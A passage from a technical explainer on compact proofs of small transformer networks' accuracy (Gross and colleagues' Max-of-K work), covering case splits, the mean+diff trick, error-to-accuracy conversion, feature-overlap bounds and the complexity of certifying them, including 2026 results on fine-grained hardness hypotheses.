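Token order matters only because of the small position corrections. For the attention scores, the proof ranks the positions before the last by how much the correction favors them. In the worst arrangement, the copies of the stand-in token sit together at one end of this ranking. If a copy of the largest token sat between two of them, swapping it with one of the two would make the result worse, so the arrangement couldn't have been the worst. If a swap makes no difference, the proof can move the copies together without changing the result. This leaves two arrangements to check instead of (K − 1)!, which is 6 for K = 4 and about 10¹⁷ for K = 20.

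Position also has a small effect on what the head outputs. The proof bounds this effect separately by assuming that all the attention goes to the most harmful position. Gross and colleagues could have found a tighter bound, but didn't because the effect is so small.

Splitting on the output token would add a fourth split, because each combination of largest, final and stand-in token has up to 63 wrong answers to rule out. The cubic proof avoids this by finding the worst wrong answer for each term separately. It uses one table of worst cases for the direct path and another for attention to each token, and computing either table takes three splits. The proof may then combine one term's contribution to wrong answer 17 with another term's contribution to wrong answer 52, even though no single wrong answer receives both. When the sequence contains only the largest token and the final one, there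 are few enough cases to check each wrong answer individually.

This leaves about 179,000 cases, 94 times fewer than the number of inputs. Most of the reduction in computation comes from doing less work per case. The checker multiplies out the query-key table, the output-value table, the direct path and the two position corrections once, which gives 12,800 numbers. After that, each case needs little more than a softmax over four scores for each arrangement. The total work grows as v³k².

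The bound of 95.3% is 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy. On average, the proof fails to count about 770,000 sequences that the network gets right.

### The sub-cubic proof

The sub-cubic proof by Gross and colleagues splits into cases by the largest and final tokens. With only these two splits, it can't check every stand-in token for each pair, so it treats all sufficiently small tokens as a group. Each case has a gap, g, and covers only sequences in which every token other than the largest is at least g below it. This includes the final token, unless it is the largest.

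This grouping is reasonable because, beyond a small gap from the largest token, it hardly matters which smaller token appears, as measurements on the trained copy with seed 123 show. Full attention to the largest token typically favors the right answer over any wrong one by at least 7. Full attention to some other token can favor a wrong answer by about 43, but a smaller token never gets that much attention. A token one below the largest gets roughly a third as much attention as the largest, so its push toward a wrong answer is equivalent to about 13, enough to outweigh the 7. The equivalent push is about 1.1 for a token three below and about 0.3 for one four below.

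The proof can find the worst values for a whole group of tokens with little computation. For each final token, it goes through the vocabulary in order and keeps a running maximum of the attention scores, so one pass gives the worst score among tokens 0 to n for every n. It also keeps a running maximum of the row differences in the output-value table, since a token's row difference is the most that attention to it can favor one answer over another. The proof then assumes that the small tokens have both worst values at once. There may be no token with both, because the token with the highest attention score need not have the largest row difference.

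About 6,300 cases remain. The work grows as v²k² for the cases plus v²d for multiplying out the tables. At a vocabulary of 64, this is about one-sixteenth of the work the cubic proof takes, and the advantage grows with the vocabulary.

#### The gap table

The proof needs a gap g for each case. If g is too small, the group includes tokens close to the largest, the check fails, and the case contributes nothing. With a g larger than needed, the check passes but the case covers fewer sequences. For example, with a largest token of 40 and two free positions, a gap of 3 allows the tokens 0 to 37 and covers about 90% of the possible fillings, while a gap of 10 covers about 60%.

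Gross and colleagues look for the smallest gap at which the network answers every covered sequence correctly. The obvious search takes longer than the brute-force proof, though they expect it would be easy to speed up. The search doesn't count toward the length of the proof, which only has to store the table of gaps and check each entry. Because the proof checks the entries, a bad one lowers the bound without making it false. The table has about 6,300 small whole numbers, fewer than the network's 8,320 weights.

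For seed 123, most gaps are between 1 and 5, and relying on them leaves out about 6.9% of sequences, which the proof counts as wrong without checking them. The proof also fails to certify sequences whose final token is just below the largest, and those the network would get right but for which the fictitious worst token makes the check fail. Gross and colleagues sketch a way to recover some of the sequences inside the gap, using extra tables that stay within the quadratic budget, but they didn't implement it.

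Counting these sequences as wrong works for accuracy, because every wrong answer scores 0. For log-loss, the proof would also need an upper bound on the network's loss on them. The approach also relies on near-ties being rare, as they are in uniformly random sequences. On a distribution made up mostly of near-ties, the same proof would certify only a very low accuracy.

### When two terms share a variable

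To save a split, a proof often has to find the worst value of two terms separately when both depend on the same variable. Suppose the margin in favor of the right answer is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where g is now a function, and the proof can only go through two variables at a time. The simplest bound is

min f(x, y) + min g(y, z).

This is valid, but the error can be arbitrarily large because the two minima may occur at different values of y, while a real input has only one y.

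It is largest when the terms nearly cancel. For example, suppose f is k(y) plus a small term and g is −k(y) plus another small term, where k(1) = 10 and k(2) = −10.

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f at x = 1 | 10.3 | −10.2 |
| f at x = 2 | 9.8 | −9.9 |
| g at z = 1 | −10.2 | 10.2 |
| g at z = 2 | −9.6 | 9.8 |

The true minimum of f + g is −0.4. The separate minima are −10.2 for f, at y = 2, and −10.2 for g, at y = 1, so the simple bound is their sum, −20.4. If the rest of the network contributed 5 to the right answer's margin, the true worst-case margin would be 4.6, but the simple bound would guarantee only −15.4, so the input would count as wrong in the proof.

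Gross and colleagues repair this with what they call the "mean+diff trick". They average g over z, the variable that f doesn't share, and move the average into the other term:

f + g = [f + average of g] + [g − average of g].

In the example, the average of g is −9.9 at y = 1 and 10 at y = 2. Adding it to f gives 0.4 and −0.1 at y = 1, and −0.2 and 0.1 at y = 2, so the minimum of the first bracket is −0.2. The second bracket contains only the deviations from the average, and its minimum is −0.3. The new bound is −0.5, close to the true minimum of −0.4, and the proof still enumerates at most two variables at once.

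In the sub-cubic proof, the shared variable is the output token. The head's contribution when it attends to the largest token depends on the largest token and the output token, while the direct path depends on the final token and the output token. The proof needs a bound for each pair of largest and final tokens, and trying every output token for each pair would add a third split, over output tokens. Without the repair, the proof finds the worst output token for each term separately.

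The repair works well because the direct path barely depends on the final token. The direct path's main effect is a mild preference for larger answers, because large numbers are more often the maximum. Averaging over final tokens captures this preference in 64 numbers, one for each output token. The proof adds these to the head's contribution before taking the worst case over output tokens, and handles the small deviations from the average separately. It treats the amount of attention on the largest token similarly, since that also varies little with the final token.

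The repair raises the average certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%, and the number of operations is about 2²¹ with or without it.

The identity holds for any function h of y that a proof subtracts from one term and adds to the other, so a proof could use the main singular component of g instead of the average. The choice of h affects only how tight the bound is, and the error is at most twice the largest difference between g and h.

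The trick can also make the bound worse when a term varies a lot along the variable that the proof averages over. Suppose f is 0 everywhere, while g is −10 or 10 depending on z at y = 1, and always −10 at y = 2. The simple bound is −10, which is exact. Averaged over z, g is 0 at y = 1 and −10 at y = 2, so the first bracket has a minimum of −10. The second bracket also has a minimum of −10, at y = 1, so the repaired bound is −20. Both bounds are valid, so a checker can compute both and keep the better one.

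Gross and colleagues built 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof by combining five ways of handling the direct path with ten ways of handling the attention scores (including the norm bounds on the attention residue), each with and without this repair. Comparing variants also gives information about the network. For instance, replacing the direct path for each final token with the average over all final tokens has little effect on the bound, which confirms that the final token hardly matters in the direct path.

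### Longer inputs

Case splits save far more work on longer sequences. Each extra token multiplies the number of inputs by 64, but each case in the cubic proof still consists of the largest token, the final token, one stand-in token and the number of copies of the stand-in. Only the number of possible copy counts and the size of each softmax grow with the sequence length K, so the work grows as K² instead of exponentially.

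Gross and colleagues tested this on 604 more networks, with sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tokens and, in one setting, a vocabulary of 128. Their sampling estimates of the true accuracy averaged at least 99.5% in every setting.

| K and vocabulary | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic operations | Sub-cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound without mean+diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
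| 4, 64 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 34.9% |
| 5, 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 2²² | 70.5% | 40.5% |
| 10, 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 2²³ | 67.4% | 53.9% |
| 10, 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 2²⁴ | 62.2% | 39.0% |
| 20, 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% | 48.6% |

For Max-of-20, the cubic proof certifies an accuracy of 88.4 ± 4.0% in under two minutes. Increasing the input from 4 tokens to 20 multiplies the computation for brute force by 2¹⁰¹ and for the cubic proof by about 16.

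When the vocabulary doubles at K = 10, the cubic proof takes about eight times as many operations, as three case splits would suggest. The sub-cubic proof takes only about twice as many after rounding to powers of two. At the doubled size, it takes about 1/128 as many operations as the cubic proof.

The cubic bound gets looser as sequences get longer, partly because the proof counts a sequence only if every free position holds a token that passed the check. If 1 of 60 smaller tokens fails, the proof still counts 97% of the sequences in a case with two free positions, but only 74% in a case with eighteen. With eighteen free positions, most of the lost sequences contain the failing token once or twice, although the failed check placed it in all eighteen.

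The mean+diff repair matters less for longer inputs. It adds 35 percentage points at K = 4 and fewer than 8 at K = 20.

### Choosing cases in other networks

The Max-of-K proofs must cover very different inputs with the same calculation, which works because the network treats those inputs alike. Gross told Filan in March 2025 that any network that generalizes must ignore some differences between inputs, and that a proof does not have to split into cases over those differences. By then, Gross had also worked on compact proofs for networks that do modular addition and group multiplication. The techniques for handling error terms in Max-of-K carried over unchanged, though they had seemed as if they might be specific to that task.

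For language models, Gross suggested a much more modest grouping. A network probably treats two capitalizations of the same word alike in almost all contexts, so a proof could merge data points that differ only in capitalization. Gross expected that a few such mergers would keep the bound useful, but that most existing interpretability work that goes beyond "the network treats these cases the same" would make it useless.

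## How an error bound becomes an accuracy bound

A row-difference bound limits how far noise can shift the attention scores, but the theorem bounds the share of inputs the network gets right. To relate the two, we can first convert the row-difference bound into steps of token size. Each step raises the unscaled attention score by about 7 (1.24 × √32), so dividing the bound by 7 gives the number of steps the noise could cancel.

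For seed 123, the bound of 5.67 comes to 0.8 steps, so the proof can still show that the model attends more to a 40 than to a 39. The bound of 43, from the product of operator norms, comes to about 6 steps, so the proof can't show whether the model attends more to a 40 or a 35. The recursive bound of 97 comes to about 14 steps, so the proof can't rule out that a 27 gets more attention than a 40. The bound of 2,732, from the product of Frobenius norms, comes to about 390 steps, but the vocabulary has only 64 tokens, so the proof can't show that the model attends more to any token than to any other.

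Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the guaranteed attention ratio falls exponentially as the error bound grows. Without noise, a 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as a 37. A bound of 5.67 lowers the guaranteed ratio to 15. With a bound of 97, the 37 could get about 700,000 times as much attention as the 40. The actual noise in seed 123 changes the ratio by less than a factor of 1.4.

### From token steps to a share of inputs

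The sub-cubic proof can make up for noise by widening the gap g, the minimum distance it requires between the largest token and all the others. If noise can cancel 6 steps, widening g by 6 restores the guaranteed attention, but the proof then covers fewer sequences.

Even without noise, the output-value part requires a gap of about 3. Three other tokens, each 2 below the largest, could together favor a wrong answer by about 11, more than the 7 or so by which attention to the largest token typically favors the right answer. If they are each 3 below, the 11 falls to about 3.2, which leaves a margin of nearly 4 for the effects of the direct path and position.

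A short argument gives the share of sequences that a gap covers. Take a sequence whose other tokens are all at least g below the largest, and lower the largest token by g − 1. It is still the largest, and the sequence now uses only 65 − g possible values. Almost every sequence on those values arises in this way exactly once, so the share is

((65 − g) / 64)⁴.

The table applies this to seed 123, adding 3 steps for the output-value part and rounding the gap to a whole number. This rough calculation doesn't appear in the paper by Gross and colleagues.

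| Bound on the row difference | Token steps | Gap needed | Share of sequences covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 | 3 | 88% |
| 5.67 | 0.8 | 4 | 83% |
| 10.7 | 1.5 | 5 | 77% |
| 43 | 6 | 9 | 59% |
| 97 | 14 | 17 | 32% |
| 2,732 | 390 | more than 64 | almost none |

The estimates are consistent with how the paper describes the individual bounds, with 10.7 as large but not unusably so, 43 as still usable and 2,732 as unusably large. A bound several times the true value can still leave most sequences covered if it amounts to only a few steps.

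The estimate of 32% for the bound of 97 is close to the certified accuracies. The two proofs that use the recursive bound certify 31.6% and 28.3% on average, and the weaker one certifies 29.3% for seed 123.

The close match is partly luck. With exact attention scores, the calculation gives 88%, but the sub-cubic proof certifies only 70.2% on average. The estimate is too high because it counts every covered sequence as correct, while the proof cannot certify some of them because its fictitious worst-case token makes a check fail. When the error bound is large, the estimate is also pulled down because the calculation applies the worst row's noise to every final token, while the algorithm gives each final token its own bound, which may be smaller.

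The calculation underestimates the accuracy bound for longer sequences. With 20 tokens, a gap of 17 would cover about 0.3% of sequences, but a proof with the recursive attention bound certifies 32.2%. Networks trained on 20 tokens probably separate tokens that are close in value more sharply relative to their noise. In a random sequence of 20 tokens, the largest exceeds the next by only about 3 on average, compared with about 13 for four tokens, so training puts more pressure on these networks to distinguish close tokens.

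### What the proofs certify

Gross and colleagues ran each type of proof on all 151 networks. In the table, "exact" means the proof multiplies out the matrices, which takes order v²d operations for v tokens and d dimensions. "Low-rank" attention proofs compute the main pattern exactly and bound the rest using order vd² operations. "Quadratic" attention proofs use order vd operations for the noise, about one pass over the weights.

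| Attention scores | Direct path | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 70.2 ± 3.3% |
| Low-rank | Exact | 67.5 ± 3.5% |
| Low-rank, singular values only | Exact | 28.4 ± 7.2% |
| Exact | Low-rank | 63.3 ± 6.2% |
| Exact | Low-rank, singular values only | about 0.0003% |
| Low-rank | Low-rank | 61.0 ± 6.0% |
| Quadratic | Exact | 31.6 ± 3.7% |
| Quadratic | Low-rank | 28.3 ± 3.6% |

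Replacing the exact attention scores with a low-rank approximation lowers the accuracy bound by less than 3 percentage points. Reducing the computation for the noise from order vd² to order vd lowers it by another 36 points.

The 28.4% for singular values alone makes the operator norm look worse than it probably is. In a separate plot of the singular-value strategy, the fitted line gives a bound of about 56% of the true accuracy for a typical network. The 28.4% in the table probably also reflects a proof without the mean+diff repair, since the sub-cubic proof drops to 34.9% without it. If so, using the operator norm instead of the row-difference inequality lowers the bound by about 11 points, and omitting the repair accounts for the rest of the drop.

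None of these approximations saves much computation in networks this small, because v²d is only twice vd² and checking the decompositions also takes work. Every proof in the table takes about 2²¹ or 2²² operations, so the exact sub-cubic proof is the best choice for these networks. The approximations do reduce the number of unexplained values in the proof. The low-rank treatment of attention lowers this number from about 2¹³ to 2¹², mainly because the 64-by-64 query-key table no longer counts as a list of unrelated entries.

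### Why the direct path fails completely

The direct path has little influence on the network's answers because its entries are only about 2.5 in size. Approximating it still lowers the accuracy bound by about 7 points, more than approximating the attention scores does, and a crude bound on it leaves no useful guarantee.

Noise in the attention scores passes through softmax, so a wider gap can make up for it, but the direct path adds its error straight to the logits, where the gap doesn't help. Even if all the attention goes to the largest token, the right answer's logit typically leads by only about 7 in the worst case. If the bound on the direct-path error is well above that, the check fails at any gap.

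The remaining 0.0003% corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are almost certainly sequences in which all four tokens are the same, which the algorithm handles separately using the exact direct path. There are 64 such sequences, and the network's copying fails for tokens below about 7, which leaves 57. The proof therefore certifies only that the network returns the repeated token for most of these 64 sequences, such as 40 for the input 40, 40, 40, 40.

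The row-difference inequality avoids this collapse with a single pass over the weights, because the direct path is a product of only two matrices, E and U. The proof therefore takes absolute values once instead of three times, as in the recursive attention bound.

Gross and colleagues also compare several versions of this bound to learn about the network. If subtracting the average over final tokens makes the bound tighter, the embeddings share a strong component that the unembedding matrix doesn't filter out well.

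### Do more faithful explanations give tighter bounds?

The low-rank proofs explain attention with a single pattern, that larger tokens get higher scores. This pattern fits some of the 151 networks better than others. One measure of the fit is the ratio of the query-key table's first singular value to its second, which averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130. A higher ratio means the table is closer to rank one, so the explanation leaves out less.

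Gross and colleagues plotted this ratio against the certified share of each network's true accuracy. For the singular-value strategy, the best-fitting line is

certified share = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44,

with an R² of 0.41, meaning that the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between networks. A network one standard deviation above the average ratio gets a bound about 2.6 points higher. In the other settings, with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, R² ranges from 0.22 to 0.42.

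Every network in the plot has the same architecture and goes through the same checking program, so proof length can't explain the trend. The trend is evidence that a proof of a given length gives a better guarantee when the explanation behind it fits the network better.

But the correlation partly follows from how the error bound is computed. The singular-value strategy bounds the noise by √2 times the largest singular value that remains after removing the main pattern. That singular value is close to the table's second singular value, which also appears in the ratio, so a network with a smaller second singular value gets a smaller error bound almost by definition. The correlation confirms that the smaller error bound still raises the certified accuracy after the later steps of the proof, but it isn't an independent test of whether the explanation is good.

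The trend is also clearest for this strategy, and more than half of the variation remains unexplained. The networks may differ in other ways that affect the bound, such as how strongly they copy tokens. An experiment that changed only the noise in a fixed network would separate these causes better than comparing networks from different random seeds.

In their review, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say without much qualification that faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs. Gross and colleagues more cautiously call the evidence suggestive. In later work on networks that perform modular addition and group operations, more detailed explanations gave better bounds, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features*. This supports the broader claim and tests the explanations more directly than the Max-of-K plot, where the ratio measures only how well one fixed explanation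 fits each network.

Across different types of proof for Max-of-K, the trend is the opposite, and proofs that use more understanding generally certify lower accuracies. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more understanding are usually also shorter, and a shorter proof discards more information about the network. The tightness of a bound therefore measures the quality of an explanation only when the proofs being compared have similar lengths.

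### The part that no proof compressed

All of these proofs multiply out the output-value table in full, which takes order v²d operations. Compressing only the attention scores and the direct path therefore can't reduce the order of a proof's total length. At best, it removes two of the three large matrix products. The quadratic proofs lose more than half of the certified accuracy, but their total length still grows as v²d.

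The method that works for attention doesn't carry over to copying. Almost everything useful in the query-key table lies in one pattern, so a proof can compute that pattern exactly and treat the rest as noise. Copying requires each of the 64 tokens to raise its own logit above all the others. A perfect copying table would have 64 equal singular values. Removing one or two leading components would leave nearly all the copying in the remainder, so a proof that bounded the remainder by its worst case would discard the behavior it needs to certify.

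Gross and colleagues link their failure to compress the table with a gap in their understanding of how the network copies 64 tokens through only 32 dimensions. They had to compute the table to show that its diagonal entries are large enough.

In his February 2024 seminar, Gross listed a possible method for checking the table using convex hulls as work in progress. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. The method was meant to reduce the work on the output-value part to order vd². In their paper, Gross and colleagues still describe the analysis as unfinished and leave compression of this part to future work.

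## Certifying that many feature directions barely overlap

A language model that represents thousands of features in fewer dimensions poses the same problem as the output-value table, on a larger scale. Even if a proof is given the direction of every feature, it still has to bound how much each feature changes the values read for the others.

### Four bounds on one reading

Suppose a network represents m features in d dimensions, and feature j has the direction fⱼ, a vector of length 1. On any input, at most s features are active, each with a strength xⱼ between −1 and 1. The network's internal state is the sum of the vectors xⱼfⱼ. To read feature i, a later part of the network takes the dot product of this state with fᵢ, which gives

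xᵢ + Σ G[i,j] xⱼ, summed over every j other than i.

Here G[i,j] = fᵢ · fⱼ is the overlap between directions fᵢ and fⱼ. The overlap matrix G is the m-by-m table of these overlaps, with ones on the diagonal. The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is the interference, which equals entry i of (G − I)x, where I is the identity matrix.

Interference is largest when the s active features are those whose directions overlap most with fᵢ, all at full strength and with signs that push the reading the same way. It then equals the sum of the s largest absolute overlaps in row i. An allowed input can reach this value, so no smaller bound on a single linear reading holds for every allowed input.

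A simpler bound uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute overlap between any two different directions. Each active feature adds at most μ, so the interference from s active features is at most sμ.

The other two bounds use lengths. A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, and x has length at most √s, so the interference is at most √s times the length of row i of G − I. The operator norm of G − I is at least the length of any of its rows, so √s times the operator norm is also an upper bound, but it is never tighter than the row-length bound.

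Computing one feature's overlaps with all the others takes about md multiplications. Bounding all m readings exactly requires every pairwise overlap, which takes order m²d operations. Computing the coherence takes just as many, so a checker that has computed it might as well use the exact sums. Finding the row lengths of G − I takes fewer operations. If F is the d-by-m matrix whose columns are the directions, row i has squared length fᵢᵀ(FFᵀ)fᵢ − 1. Since FFᵀ is only d by d, a checker can find all the row lengths, or the operator norm, in order md² operations.

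### Ten thousand random directions

With 10,000 random feature directions in 1,000 dimensions, the overlaps roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. At most 20 features are active at once, and 20 with random signs typically produce interference of about √20 × 0.032 = 0.14. That does little harm to a signal of 1, but the bounds on the interference are much larger.

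| Bound on the interference | How to compute it | Value | Order of cost for all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | sum of the 20 largest overlaps in the row | 2.1 | m²d |
| Coherence | 20 × largest overlap anywhere | 3.6 | m²d |
| Row length | √20 × length of the row | 14 | md² |
| Operator norm | √20 × operator norm of G − I | 73 | md² |

The 20 largest of a feature's 9,999 overlaps average about 0.107, so they add up to about 2.1. The coherence, which is the largest of about 50 million overlaps, is roughly 0.18. The squared overlaps in a row add up to about 10, so the row's length is about 3.2, and multiplying that by √20 gives 14. The last bound uses the largest eigenvalue of G, which is near (√10 + 1)², or 17.3, by the standard formula for random matrices. Subtracting 1 for the identity leaves 16.3.

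The row-length bound is loose because it includes all 9,999 overlaps, although only 20 features can be active. The coherence bound uses the maximum overlap for each active feature but includes only those 20. With more than about 300 active features, the row-length bound would be tighter.

Even the exact worst case is twice the signal. Some set of 20 features adds 2.1 to the reading, so no bound that covers every set can be lower than that. Such sets are extremely rare. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features from the other 9,999, and for a random choice with random signs, the interference exceeds 1 roughly once in a trillion times.

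A proof can therefore do better only by using cases that exclude combinations of features that never occur together in the data. If a case covers only inputs whose active features all come from a known list, the exact worst case falls as the list gets shorter.

| Other features on the list | Exact worst case |
|---|---|
| 9,999 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 |

The bound in the last row uses the exact set of 20 features that may be active, but not their strengths. If strengths can't be negative, harmful overlaps must all have the same sign. This restriction roughly halves the 0.5 but lowers the 2.1 only to about 2.0.

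These figures assume that the overlap between two features is unrelated to whether they occur together. A trained network may do better, because an overlap doesn't hurt its performance when the two features are never active on the same input. Training therefore mainly reduces overlaps between features that do occur together, and a proof benefits from this only if its cases distinguish those features from the ones that don't.

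### How small the largest overlap can be

Better directions than random ones exist, but the Welch bound limits how much they can help. The eigenvalues of G add up to m, the sum of its diagonal. At most d of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when all d are equal to m/d, so it is at least m²/d. This sum also equals the sum of the squared entries of G. The diagonal contributes m, which leaves at least m²/d − m for the m(m − 1) overlaps. The largest overlap can't be below their root-mean-square size, so

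μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

In the example, the limit is 0.030, about one-sixth of the coherence of random directions. When m is much larger than d, the limit is close to 1/√d.

The same argument shows that choosing better directions can't make the length-based bounds useful. For any 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of G is at least m/d = 10, so the operator-norm bound is at least 9√20, or about 40. The squared row lengths of G − I average at least 9, so some feature has a row-length bound of at least 13.

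The coherence bound can help only when few features are active. It guarantees interference below 1 only if s is less than 1/μ, which is at most about √d. In the example, the limit is 33 active features for the best conceivable directions and 5 for random ones. A network that distinguishes strength 1 from strength 0 with a cutoff at 1/2 needs interference below 1/2, which lowers these limits to 16 and 2. Kümmerle and Mixon (2026), in *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))*, trace the same "square-root bottleneck" through the literature on compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.

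A network can write a feature along one direction and read it along another. For example, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6, but reading them with (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) gives no interference. This method can remove all interference only if there are no more features than dimensions.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that separate reading vectors don't remove the square-root limit. To read each of m features to within a fixed error, whichever s of them are active, a network needs at least order (s²/log s) · log(m/s) dimensions, and order s² log m are enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore takes about four times as many dimensions. A nonlinear decoder that finds the sparsest combination of features explaining the whole state needs only order s log(m/s) dimensions, but adding a bias and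 an activation function to each linear reading doesn't help much.

The lower bound starts from the fact that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry. Applying this fact to every large group of features shows that many pairs interfere. Some reading must then receive interference from at least 2s features, at least s of which shift it in the same direction.

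In the example, with random directions and 20 active features, the exact worst case falls below 1 only at about 4,500 dimensions and below 1/2 only at about 18,000. With 18,000 dimensions, all 10,000 features could be perpendicular.

### The joint error of many readings

A layer that reads many features at once is affected by their combined error. Adding up the separate worst cases overstates this error, because no single input is the worst for every feature. The standard measure of the joint error is the restricted isometry property. A set of directions has this property with constant δ if every x with at most s nonzero entries satisfies

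(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Fx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²,

where the double bars mean length. In terms of overlaps, pick any s features, take the s-by-s block of G that belongs to them and subtract the identity. The property says that the operator norm of what remains is at most δ, whichever features one picks. The errors in the readings of the active features, taken together as a vector, then have length at most δ‖x‖.

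Coherence also bounds δ. Each row of the block contains s − 1 overlaps of size at most μ, so δ is at most (s − 1)μ, which is 0.57 for the best conceivable directions in the example. The signs of the overlaps also matter, as they did for products of noise matrices. Kümmerle and Mixon prove a lower limit on what any method that ignores the signs can certify. This limit is 0.27 in the example, and as d grows, such methods can keep the error small only while s grows more slowly than d^(2/3).

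Computing δ exactly would mean checking every set of s features, and no shortcut is likely to work for all matrices. In *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) prove that testing for the property is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would show that P = NP. They start from the known result that it is hard to decide whether a matrix has s linearly dependent columns. If F has such columns, then Fx = 0 for some nonzero sparse x, and the property fails for every δ below 1.

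That proof relies on values of δ extremely close to 1, which are of little practical interest. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (Weed, 2017) shows that, for every δ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish matrices that have the property from matrices that fail even a weaker version of it, with s lowered and δ raised by certain constant factors.

The search for a certificate doesn't count toward proof length, so a certificate that is hard to find would still be useful if it were quick to check. The two reductions make it unlikely that every matrix with the property has such a certificate. In both, a certificate that the property holds would also certify that some instance of an NP-hard search problem has no solution. If every matrix with the property had a certificate that could be checked in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity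 theorists expect.

These statements concern worst-case matrices. Bandeira and colleagues point out that some matrices are easy to certify, for instance through coherence when s is small. For random matrices, Weed cites a hardness result that depends on a further assumption about finding unusually dense parts of a graph.

### Checking every pair

Computing coherence requires no search over sets because coherence depends only on pairs of directions. In the example, computing all the overlaps takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in under a second. But the work grows with the square of the number of features, while the directions consist of only md numbers. In 2025, Gross told Filan that finding a faster method than checking every pair would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless someone chose the directions systematically.

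Gross didn't name the open problems, but a close match is the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether any two of n vectors of zeros and ones are perpendicular. Under the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, for any fixed ε above 0, no algorithm solves this problem in time n^(2−ε) once the number of dimensions is a large enough multiple of log n.

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2G[i,j], so the closest pair has the largest overlap and the furthest pair has the most negative. *On the Difference Between Closest, Furthest, and Orthogonal Pairs* (2017) shows that, if the hypothesis is true, finding the furthest pair takes essentially quadratic time even in very few dimensions. The same holds for finding the closest pair between two sets. According to *On Closest Pair in Euclidean Metric* (2018), finding the closest pair within one set is as hard as finding it between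 two.

#### What the 2026 refutations changed

The best-known argument for the orthogonal vectors hypothesis was that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would have refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula of n variables whose clauses each involve k of them. Under SETH, the time needed to solve k-SAT gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as k grows.

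In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore also the stronger SETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered. These refutations don't give a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors, because the argument from SETH only shows that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give one for k-SAT. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, lists the hardness of orthogonal vectors among the consequences of SETH and notes that such consequences may still be true.

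The other refutations did not disprove the hypothesis either. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, about finding three numbers that add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis, about distances in a network of roads or links. Its method gives faster algorithms for many related problems, but not for orthogonal vectors. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) removed another reason to believe that orthogonal vectors is hard when the vectors have a moderate number of dimensions, which the hyperclique hypothesis had implied.

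*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) confirms that the orthogonal vectors hypothesis is still open and that the new k-SAT algorithms aren't known to refute it. The best known algorithm is still only slightly faster than checking every pair, and its advantage shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

The remaining evidence is that nobody has found a much faster algorithm in decades, and that proofs rule one out for restricted kinds of computation. Chukhin proves that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need close to n² gates once the number of dimensions is a large enough power of log n. This is only modest support, because such circuits need exponentially many gates just to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and the recent refutations all used algebraic algorithms, as Fischer observes.

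Gross's remark therefore still holds, but with weaker support than in 2025. Even a refutation might make little practical difference. The new exponent for 3SUM is 1.9992 instead of 2, which saves less than 1% for 10,000 items, before counting any extra overhead.

One of the new algorithms, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, does compute overlaps. It calculates a chosen subset of the entries in a matrix product faster than computing them one at a time, as long as the subset is sparse enough. This would suit a proof that needs only the overlaps between features that occur together. But the speedup is guaranteed only when the number of features exceeds roughly the eighth power of the number of dimensions, or about 10²⁵ features in 1,000 dimensions.

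The hypothesis also doesn't quite fit compact proofs. It concerns algorithms given only the vectors, while a proof can also include hints from the search. It also concerns the hardest sets of vectors, and feature directions may be easier. *Faster Algorithms for Average-Case Orthogonal Vectors and Closest Pair Problems* (2024) addresses random inputs, for which faster methods exist. A proof could use such a method only if the method never missed a large overlap among the feature directions being checked.

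### Directions chosen by a rule

Gross's alternative is to choose directions by a rule that guarantees small overlaps, so nobody has to compare them. In mutually unbiased bases, for example, each basis consists of d perpendicular unit vectors, and every vector has an overlap of size exactly 1/√d with every vector in any other basis.

One construction uses complex numbers. Take an odd prime p and whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1. The direction for (a, b) has p entries, numbered from x = 0 to p − 1, and entry x is

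e^(2πi(ax² + bx)/p) / √p.

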